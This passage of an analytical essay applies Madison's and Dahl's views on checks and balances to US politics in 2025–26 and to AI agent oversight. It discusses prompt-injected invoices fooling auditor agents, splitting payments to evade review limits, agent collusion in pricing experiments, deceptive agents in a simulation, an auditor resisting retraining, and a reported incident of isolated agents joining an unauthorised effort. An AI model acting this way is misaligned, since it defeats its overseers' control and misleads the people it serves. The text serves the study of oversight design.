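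A Madisonian can point out that an independently elected legislature had the power to overrule the president and used it, though a follower of Dahl can answer that the vote might never have happened if the crowd had stayed home or the soldiers had fired. Weingast's account fits the details best because the constitution let a simple majority vote end martial law, so soldiers and citizens knew what the rule required as soon as the Assembly had voted.

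The American evidence since January 2025 is more mixed, and the conflict is not over. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. That month, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argued in "The Path to American Authoritarianism" that the main danger was a government using its agencies to make opposition so costly that donors, firms and other critics would withdraw from politics. This resembles Dahl's point about the costs of suppression and toleration, except that here the government raises its opponents' costs.

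President Donald Trump's orders against particular law firms, which began in March 2025, came close to an experiment. They threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and by the end of June federal district judges had ruled for all four. Nine other large firms made deals with the president, promising a combined total of almost $1 billion in free legal work. The courts protected the firms that sued but could do nothing for those that preferred to settle, even though these firms had money, connections and legal expertise.

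States and businesses also went to court. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while Illinois challenged the deployment. Small importers and a dozen states were among those who challenged his broadest tariffs, and in February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the emergency law he had used did not authorise them. Congress, whose power over taxation was at stake, had not stopped the tariffs, partly because most Republicans were loyal to their president. But the Court had granted most of the administration's emergency requests during 2025, so its record as a restraint is uneven.

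Madison's defenders can say that judges with permanent tenure did what Madison intended in Federalist 51, and that federalism gave the states a way to fight back. They can also explain Congress's weakness in Madisonian terms. Carey (2009), in *The Separation of Powers in United States of America*, argued that political parties helped presidents gain power at Congress's expense without any amendment to the original design. But if parties and habits can change the balance this much without a change in the text, then the text was not what kept the balance before.

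A comparison of two state legislatures favours Dahl. In 2025, Trump pressed Republican states to redraw their congressional districts early to help the party. The Texas legislature did so in August. In December, the Indiana Senate refused by 31 votes to 19, with 21 of its 40 Republicans voting no. Both states had two chambers, Republican majorities and the legal power to redraw the map, so their formal checks cannot explain the different results. Indiana's senators may have objected to breaking the custom of redrawing districts once a decade, or they may have listened to voters who objected. Dahl would count either as a social restraint.

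## AI agents in opposed roles: what would count as a difference of interest?

The Texas and Indiana legislatures had the same legal power to refuse a new map, but only Indiana's used it. Similarly, engineers can give one AI agent the power to block another, but the agent may not use it. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as sending messages or moving money with little supervision. Engineers can easily tell one agent to propose, another to approve and a third to review, but a reader of Dahl would ask what could make the second agent withhold its approval.

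Four works propose divided powers for AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls its design Madisonian and cites Federalist 10 and 51, but not Dahl. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, the economic historian Douglass North, and Ackerman's work on constitutions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) builds on the sociologist Talcott Parsons. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) credits the principle of checks and balances to a 2025 work by Chang. Dahl's argument was about people, so applying it to these designs is an inference, as is the payment example below, and neither is a finding of any of the four works.

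### Rules that need no motive

Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, divides an organisation's computer systems into seven layers and spreads the power to act over three of them. Language models in one layer propose an action. In a second layer, a program called a policy engine applies written rules to the proposal and always gives the same verdict on the same facts. If it approves, a third layer issues a digital permit, and a checkpoint stops any action without one. In Goujon's example, the language models propose rerouting network traffic to increase sales. The policy engine rejects the proposal because a rule forbids rerouting while engineers are installing new software.

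The policy engine can do this without ambition. An agent with no way around a checkpoint cannot ignore it the way officials could ignore Madison's parchment barriers. The motives of the people who write the rules still matter, and the engine also depends on whatever supplies its facts. Goujon tries to protect both the rules and the facts. Two people have to sign any change that gives the agents more freedom, while one person can order a restriction. Nobody may both draft and audit the rules for the same area. The engine will return a wrong verdict if it receives false information, so important facts must come from components other than the agent under review.

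Goujon argues that these arrangements make collusion between the layers difficult, but he calls the argument heuristic and offers no formal proof or measurements. He also admits that an attacker who captured the agent in charge of the policy engine could defeat the arrangement without help. The two signatures raise the original difficulty again, this time among humans. If both signatories report to a director who wants a rule relaxed, their separate titles may not give either a reason to refuse.

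### Refusal with money at stake

Ruan and Zhang design a system for agents that belong to different owners and do business together over the internet. The agents propose and vote on working rules, written as smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that run automatically. Software carries out the work within those rules, and humans judge disputes. Humans also write the founding rules, which the agents cannot amend. The system aims to make unconstitutional laws "impossible, not merely punishable", so an automatic check tests each new rule before it takes effect. The check tests whether the rule stays within budget, asks for abilities that agents have, respects the separation of branches and fits with other tasks.

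As in Goujon's design, the check can enforce only what its rules express. A payment to a fraudulent supplier may be well within budget. Ruan and Zhang therefore add penalties. Every agent traces back to a human owner who puts down a deposit and can lose some or all of it if the agent misbehaves. This is an external check in Dahl's sense, although the penalty falls on the owner and not on the agent. It deters cheating if

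chance of detection × deposit × share of the deposit forfeited > profit from cheating.

Suppose an owner has deposited £1,000 and would forfeit all of it if a fraud were detected. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is £500, enough to deter a fraud worth £300. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, the expected penalty is £200 and the fraud pays. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that detection becomes less reliable when the agents checking one another all run on the same model.

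The human judges also put down deposits, to make them expensive to bribe. On a panel of seven, each judge deposits one-seventh of the project's value, and a briber would have to cover at least five deposits, or about 71 per cent of that value. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be economically irrational. But someone who could steal the project's whole value would still gain about 29 per cent of it, so the conclusion holds only if a thief could take no more than the bribes cost.

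This system depends more on good character than Madison's did. It assumes that most owners are reasonable and that enough judges act in good faith. Ruan and Zhang concede that if the judges are compromised and most of the agents are hostile, nothing is left to stop them.

The voting rule could also favour the rich. Each agent has one vote, so an owner who can afford deposits for fifty agents would apparently have fifty votes. The system checks for groups of agents whose rankings of proposals are suspiciously similar, but it may miss small groups and those that coordinate only on important votes.

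Ruan's earlier paper addresses a narrower problem, that of a single agent that plans a task, carries it out and then evaluates its own work. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly", and it resembles the accumulation of powers that Madison called tyranny in Federalist 47. Under Ruan's remedy, contracts fix the terms of the task, an agent performs it in secure hardware, and a separate body checks the result before anyone can use it. Overseers belong to different institutions from the agents they oversee, which makes it harder for an agent to control its overseer but does not by itself give the overseer a reason to object.

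The two papers also differ on how individually well-behaved agents would act as a group. Ruan warns that they may end up colluding. Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that the group will behave as humans intend if each agent is aligned with its own owner and the owners are accountable. The claims are compatible if deposits and judges prevent the collusion, but there is no evidence yet that they would. As of April 2026, Ruan and Zhang had published their hypotheses but no results beyond small pilot studies.

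The planned experiment comes close to testing Dahl's question. Groups of 200 agents will work with no rules, then with rules stated in their instructions, then with rules enforced by smart contracts, and finally with contracts, financial incentives and a judge. If incentives make agents more reliable than enforced rules alone, that would suggest stakes matter. However, the last step adds both the incentives and the judge, so the results would not show which of them had helped.

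The stakes in the experiment will also be partly make-believe, because the owners are simulated and the judge is a fixed set of decision rules. The designers give 60 per cent of the agents a cooperative persona, 25 per cent a self-interested one and 15 per cent a hostile one, so much of what looks like a difference of interest will be another assigned role.

### Is AI a party with interests of its own?

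Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. A system counts as an actor if others have to plan around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts would be one example.

The three human parties might refuse something for obvious reasons. Residents, for example, may not want the police to use an algorithm that keeps sending patrols to their street, and one of the paper's proposals would let communities veto such systems. The paper also proposes competing public, private and open-source AI, overseers who can demand documents, and limits on how long an AI system may hold decision-making authority without renewal. These measures give power to people who have something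 to lose, so they are closer to Dahl's social checks than a second program with different instructions would be.

The case for AI as a counterweight is much weaker. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list ways each actor can check the others. Their examples for AI include moving faster than regulators, spreading misinformation and manipulating people's choices. These are ways of exercising power, but none would stop a government from imprisoning its critics.

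AI systems, by their own account, also derive their authority from the people and institutions that use them. If one company trains a system, runs it and can switch it off, the system has little independence from the company, just as Soviet trade unions had little independence from the Communist Party. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave open whether different kinds of training would produce AI systems with different incentives.

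### One payment and four auditors

Suppose a company's AI agent drafts a payment of £48,000 to a supplier. The company has told a copy of the same model to audit the payment, and the copy can block it. In one version, a fraudster has forged a letter that changes the supplier's bank details. In the other, the payment is a bribe to win the company a contract, and both agents have the emails that prove it. The auditor could differ from the drafter in its role, its information, its trained goals or its principal (the person or firm it serves).

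| What differs | The auditor | Forged bank details | Bribe that helps the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | A copy told to audit | Caught if a second look helps | Blocked only if the instruction is enough |
| Information | A copy that can see the supplier's confirmed account | Caught by comparing the accounts | No new reason to block it |
| Trained goal | A model trained to stop improper payments | Caught if training covered such letters | Blocked if training covered bribery |
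| Principal | An agent of a bank that has promised to refund fraud | The bank has a reason to catch it | The bank has little reason to block it unless it shares the penalty |

An assigned role can help a little. A model told to look for fraud may examine bank details that it would just copy when filling in a form. But whoever controls the instructions can remove the opposition by changing a sentence, and an outsider may be able to interfere too, for example by hiding text in an invoice that tells the auditor to approve it. Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on AI agents succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time on average across ten kinds of task. A role that exists only as text is open to this kind of attack, though newer models may resist it better.

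Giving the agents different information helps more with the forged letter. An auditor that can see the account the supplier confirmed last year will notice the change even if its goals and training are identical to the drafter's. The record has to reach the auditor independently of the drafter, whose summary might repeat the forged number. Ruan and Zhang deliberately give each branch different information. The agents that make rules see how well past work went but not the details of how it was done, while the agents that do the work see their contracts but not the debates behind them. Separating information this way can prevent many mistakes even when the agents have the same interests. It doesn't help in the bribery case, because both agents already have the facts.

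A difference in trained goals is more durable than a difference in instructions. Training makes a model tend to produce results that score well, and this tendency can work like a motive whether or not the model wants anything. During training, the company could score the drafter on paying suppliers promptly and the auditor on stopping improper payments.

The scoring has to penalize the auditor for blocking good payments, though. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are improper, and the auditor earns a point for each of those it blocks. If it loses nothing for blocking a good payment, it can get a perfect 10 by blocking everything. If it loses a tenth of a point for each good payment it blocks, blocking everything scores minus 89.

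The company also controls the auditor's training, so if the auditor blocks a profitable bribe, the company can train a more obliging auditor. This control is a bit like control over both an official's appointment and pay, which Madison wanted to keep away from rival branches.

An auditor that works for the bank comes closest to what Madison had in mind, because the bank loses £48,000 if it approves the forged payment. The bank still has to get the agent to act in the bank's interest. Ruan and Zhang describe this as a familiar agency problem, in which an owner cannot fully observe what an agent knows or does. The bank can at least test and replace its auditor, and the company cannot retrain it.

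The bank's interest may also make it too cautious. If it earns a £50 fee for a good payment and loses £48,000 on a fraudulent one, it does better to refuse any payment with a fraud risk above about one in a thousand. The supplier would then wait for many good payments. In the bribery case, the bank might not object unless the law would punish it for its part in the payment.

Giving both agents the same information and then swapping their instructions can help separate interest from role. If the other agent now raises the objections, the opposition came from the instructions. If the bank's agent keeps raising them, the opposition probably came from that agent's training or from the bank's choices about how to build and run it.

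### A constitution with no society behind it?

The first auditor, which differs from the drafter only in its instructions, resembles a constitution with no independent groups to support it. Both depend on the same company, much as Alabama's attorney general and judges depended on the same white electorate. Adding more auditors wouldn't create independent groups, because one company would still control every copy. Unlike the organisations Dahl relied on, an auditor has only the memory and tools its operator provides, and it cannot strike or hire a lawyer.

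AI agents differ from citizens and officials in ways that count against this comparison. Madison had to work with the ambitions people already had, whereas designers can try to train the motives they need. They can also test an auditing agent on 10,000 forged invoices and correct its faults before giving it access to a real bank account. The founders could not test a presidency this way. An agent also has no political allies or elections to win unless someone builds a system that includes them, so Dahl's evidence about how officials behave does not automatically apply to it.

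Code can also enforce a formal rule directly. A president's veto needs other people's cooperation, but a payment program that requires a permit won't send the money without one. This answers Dahl well if the aim is to stop an agent from making a mistake or exceeding its authority, but poorly if the aim is to restrain the company, because its staff can usually change the code. An internal auditor may be enough for the forged letter, but for the bribe someone outside the company needs the power to refuse and a reason to use it. Dahl's critique therefore applies more strongly to the people who run the agents than to the agents themselves.

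Even with AI agents, designers can't fully rely on training to produce the motives they want. They choose the examples and the scores, but they can't directly observe what goal a model has acquired. An AI auditor that catches every forged invoice in a test may have learned to spot some quirk of the test invoices. Testing can reduce this risk but won't cover every trick a fraudster might invent.

### How opposed should the agents be?

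To give an AI auditor the kind of motive Madison wanted officials to have, designers would have to train it to protect its own power to block payments. It might then exaggerate the risk of fraud or resist attempts to retrain it. Madison could reasonably use politicians' ambition because they would be ambitious anyway, but designers would be creating an ambition that need not exist.

Ruan describes a simulated economy called La Serenissima in which 31.4 per cent of the agents began to deceive others during crises, although nobody had explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents accumulated wealth 234 per cent faster than the honest ones. Ruan blames the absence of institutions that would have punished deception. That may be right, but one simulation without such institutions cannot show how well they would have worked. The simulation does suggest that competition between agents can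 produce deceit as well as vigilance.

A safer kind of opposition would be limited to a specific question, such as whether a payment is proper. Opposing lawyers argue for different results but accept the same judge and rules of evidence. Dahl thought that polyarchy needed agreement on norms as well as competing groups. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly say that America's patchwork of institutions rested on "a shared constitutional project". Ruan and Zhang and Goujon put most of the shared rules into code or signed policies that agents cannot change.

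The drafter and the auditor would need some shared rules too. Both should treat a blocked payment as blocked until a person reviews it, and neither should interfere with the people who can switch it off. If the auditor reviews only payments above £10,000, the drafter should not split £48,000 into five payments of £9,600. Programmers can prevent that trick by adding up payments to the same supplier, but the drafter could then spread the money over several supplier names. Since no list of forbidden tricks will be complete, the designers would have to train both agents to respect the purpose of the limit. But the same training may give both agents the same mistaken idea of what the limit allows, and the auditor may then approve all five payments.

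## Do AI models differ enough to check one another?

If an AI auditor has the same mistaken idea of a payment limit as the agent it audits, it will not notice the mistake. In the bribery example, the auditor has the emails and could notice the problem, but it shares the agent's goal and so has no reason to object. A company might fix a shared error by buying its auditor from a different developer, but the new model would still work for the same company and so could still share the agent's goal.

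Researchers study shared errors by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. The closest evidence on shared goals comes from simulated markets in which AI agents set prices or output for rival sellers. In none of the experiments below does one agent approve or refuse another's payment, so the results apply to auditors only by analogy.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two good models will often agree just because both are usually right. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose a researcher finds that both are wrong on 12 per cent.

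| Result | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Both right or both wrong | 68% | 84% |

A measure called error consistency divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible:

(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

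An auditor adds less protection when it shares the drafter's mistakes, as a rival branch of government would if it failed whenever elections did. If the drafter gets 20 of 100 payments wrong, an equally accurate auditor misses 4 of those errors when its mistakes are independent, and 12 when its score for shared mistakes is 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure with CAPA, which counts two models as agreeing only when they give the same answer. If they give different wrong answers, a person comparing them can see that at least one has made a mistake. CAPA also takes account of the probability each model gives to each answer. If every question has four options, two independent models that are both wrong will match a third of the time, so the expected agreement is 64 + 4/3, or 65.3 per cent. If the two models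 in the example match on 8 of their 12 shared failures, they agree on 80 per cent of questions and score 0.42.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, such pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

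Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but models from different developers can also make the same ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for developer and architecture.

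Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Both teams used the same public leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent. Developers have also since replaced most of the models on it. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that better models will automatically be better checks on one another.

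Shared mistakes also affect how models mark each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

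Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it can be explained without anything like loyalty. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will accept that answer whoever wrote it. The experiment therefore measures judges' failure to notice mistakes. Its scores can't show how often a judge recognised a mistake but failed to object.

Similar models can make separate organisations less independent too. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the model's top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, so the gap may not all be error. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms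 suggests.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Adding more judges is an obvious response, and a standard formula estimates how much it helps. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With no correlation, ten judges are worth ten. With perfect correlation, they are worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With the same average correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Madison could likewise expect less protection from a large number of interests when groups shared a common passion.

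The evidence is mixed on whether adding a model from another developer helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, and averaged 0.24 between different models. Different models were therefore better than near copies, but they still shared many errors. On one dataset, judges from the same model family were clearly more alike than judges from different families, yet the whole panel was worth only 3.36 independent judges.

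*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shopping, is more encouraging. The correlation between its 21 judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

Some of this shared error may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that agreement looks excessive only relative to a baseline that the researcher chooses, and that the usual baseline ignores differences in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get every easy question and 60 per cent of the hard ones right. Suppose also that their errors on the hard questions are independent. Each model is right 80 per cent of the time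 overall, so the usual baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. They are both wrong on 8 per cent, and their error consistency is 0.25, but the excess comes entirely from the differences in difficulty.

Difficulty probably does not fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *Nine Judges*, 51 per cent of the errors on items that every judge got wrong were verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5 per cent of all items. This looks more like a shared bias than an effect of difficulty.

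The forged letter gets through whatever the cause, so the cause doesn't change how far a company should trust its auditor. It does matter for choosing a fix. If the forgery is too good for any model to spot, an auditor from another developer won't help, but access to the supplier's confirmed bank details might.

### Rivals with a common interest

Sellers compete for customers, but they all gain if prices stay high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Any seller could end the collusion by charging less, much as an auditor could block a payment. These experiments therefore come closer to testing whether agents fail to object, although an agent may also keep its price high because it hasn't worked out that a cut would be profitable.

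*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model of when undercutting is profitable. In an example with invented numbers, two sellers each earn 10 a round while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts earns 14 once, then 6 a round after its rival retaliates. Collusion lasts if both sellers value next round's profit at least half as much as this round's, because (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 6) = 0.5. If the rival has only a one-in-four chance of noticing each cut, the threshold rises to 0.8.

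Keppo and colleagues then had AI agents play a pricing game for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each pairing. Most of the agents used the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their instructions specified how much to value future profit.

| The two sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
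| Only one can see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Changing an agent's goals or knowledge weakened collusion, while changing the model's size hardly did. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in time horizons itself disrupts coordination. At first sight, these results are what a reader of Dahl would predict.

The table does not support that conclusion very well. The mixed pair's 10 per cent is about halfway between 22 and 0, as one would expect if each short-sighted seller pulled the price down. Two short-sighted sellers had identical goals and did not collude at all. So the content of the goals mattered, and there is no sign that having different goals had a separate effect. The information result has a similar gap, since Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. The lower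 price might be due to unequal information or just to less information.

They found better evidence that difference hinders collusion when they paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, a much simpler program that learns prices by trial and error. Earlier research had shown that Q-learning agents can collude with each other, and the language models in this study did the same. In mixed pairs, the two never settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. The Q-learning agent disrupted collusion because it did not respond to the language model's attempts to coordinate. An auditor that ignores the drafter's signals may be useful, but it also has to recognise an improper payment.

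The sellers in all these pairings had separate profits, yet many still kept prices high at the customers' expense. Having separate owners is therefore not enough to make agents check one another. The bank's auditor likewise had little reason to block the bribe.

### Written rules and enforced ones

If agents share an interest in collusion, a designer can try to forbid it or make it unprofitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a market with two sellers and two products. The sellers could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

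In the first set of 90 runs, the agents had no rules against dividing the market. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a program monitored each firm's output for signs of market division and imposed penalties. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could include suspension from the market.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
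|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference, as Madison would have expected of a parchment barrier. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models tested, but it took 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

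This is the strongest result here for people who want to build checks into AI systems. It does not depend on an enforcer with ambitions of its own, because the enforcement program applied fixed thresholds and used no language model. Its penalties worked on agents that still pursued profit. But as with the policy engine in Goujon's design, somebody outside the market has to want the rules enforced and keep control of the program.

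The size of the effect is less certain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion partly by the same signs that the program punished, so the agents might have learned to avoid those signs while restraining competition in other ways. Total profits were about 16 per cent lower than in the runs without rules, which suggests a real change, but the fines account for some of the drop. The agents under enforcement also received a new notice about their status every round, while the wording of the ban never changed. Runs with notices but no fines would show how much the notices did on their own.

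Pairing models from different developers did not reduce collusion in this market. With no rules in force, collusion averaged 3.22 on a scale from 0 to 4 for the three mixed pairs and 2.98 for the three pairs of identical models.

### Four developers in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, got a different result with a larger mixture, running four sellers in a market on inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The score is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 when they earn as much as a monopoly would.

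When all four sellers used the same model, Anthropic's scored 79, Google's 72, DeepSeek's 24 and OpenAI's −15. OpenAI's score was negative because its model usually drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed fiercely.

Mixing models from two developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Google's and Anthropic's models together scored 92, higher than either did alone. Google's model opened every run at a price of 3.00 and Anthropic's at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. They cut prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, each responded with a cut only about one time in five. Together, these pricing habits kept prices high.

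With one model from each of the four developers, the score fell to 2, compared with an average of 40 for the single-model markets. Customers got 94 per cent of the benefit that full competition would have given them over a monopoly. Lee collected the runs in two batches on successive days, and the drop was almost the same in both. But the statistical support is borderline. After correction for testing seven mixtures, two tests gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.117, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05.

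It is also unclear whether variety caused the drop. The four-way market included OpenAI's model, whose prices kept moving. Markets that paired that model with Anthropic's or DeepSeek's scored just as low, at −4 and −11, although the pairing with Google's scored 35. Lee did not test a market that mixed only the other three developers' models, so the drop may have come more from one erratic seller than from the differences among the four. An auditor that blocked payments at random would also disrupt collusion, but companies would not keep using it.

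### An incident outside the experiments

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined one unauthorised effort. This suggests that having many agents does not provide many independent decisions, even when their operator intends to keep them apart.

This case does not test Dahl's argument, because the agents all belonged to one company and there was no comparison group whose members had different owners or different things to lose. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the agents that joined had a common goal or had failed to recognise that the effort was off limits. The 500 or so that did not take part are not evidence of a working check, because an agent can stay out of something without trying to stop it.
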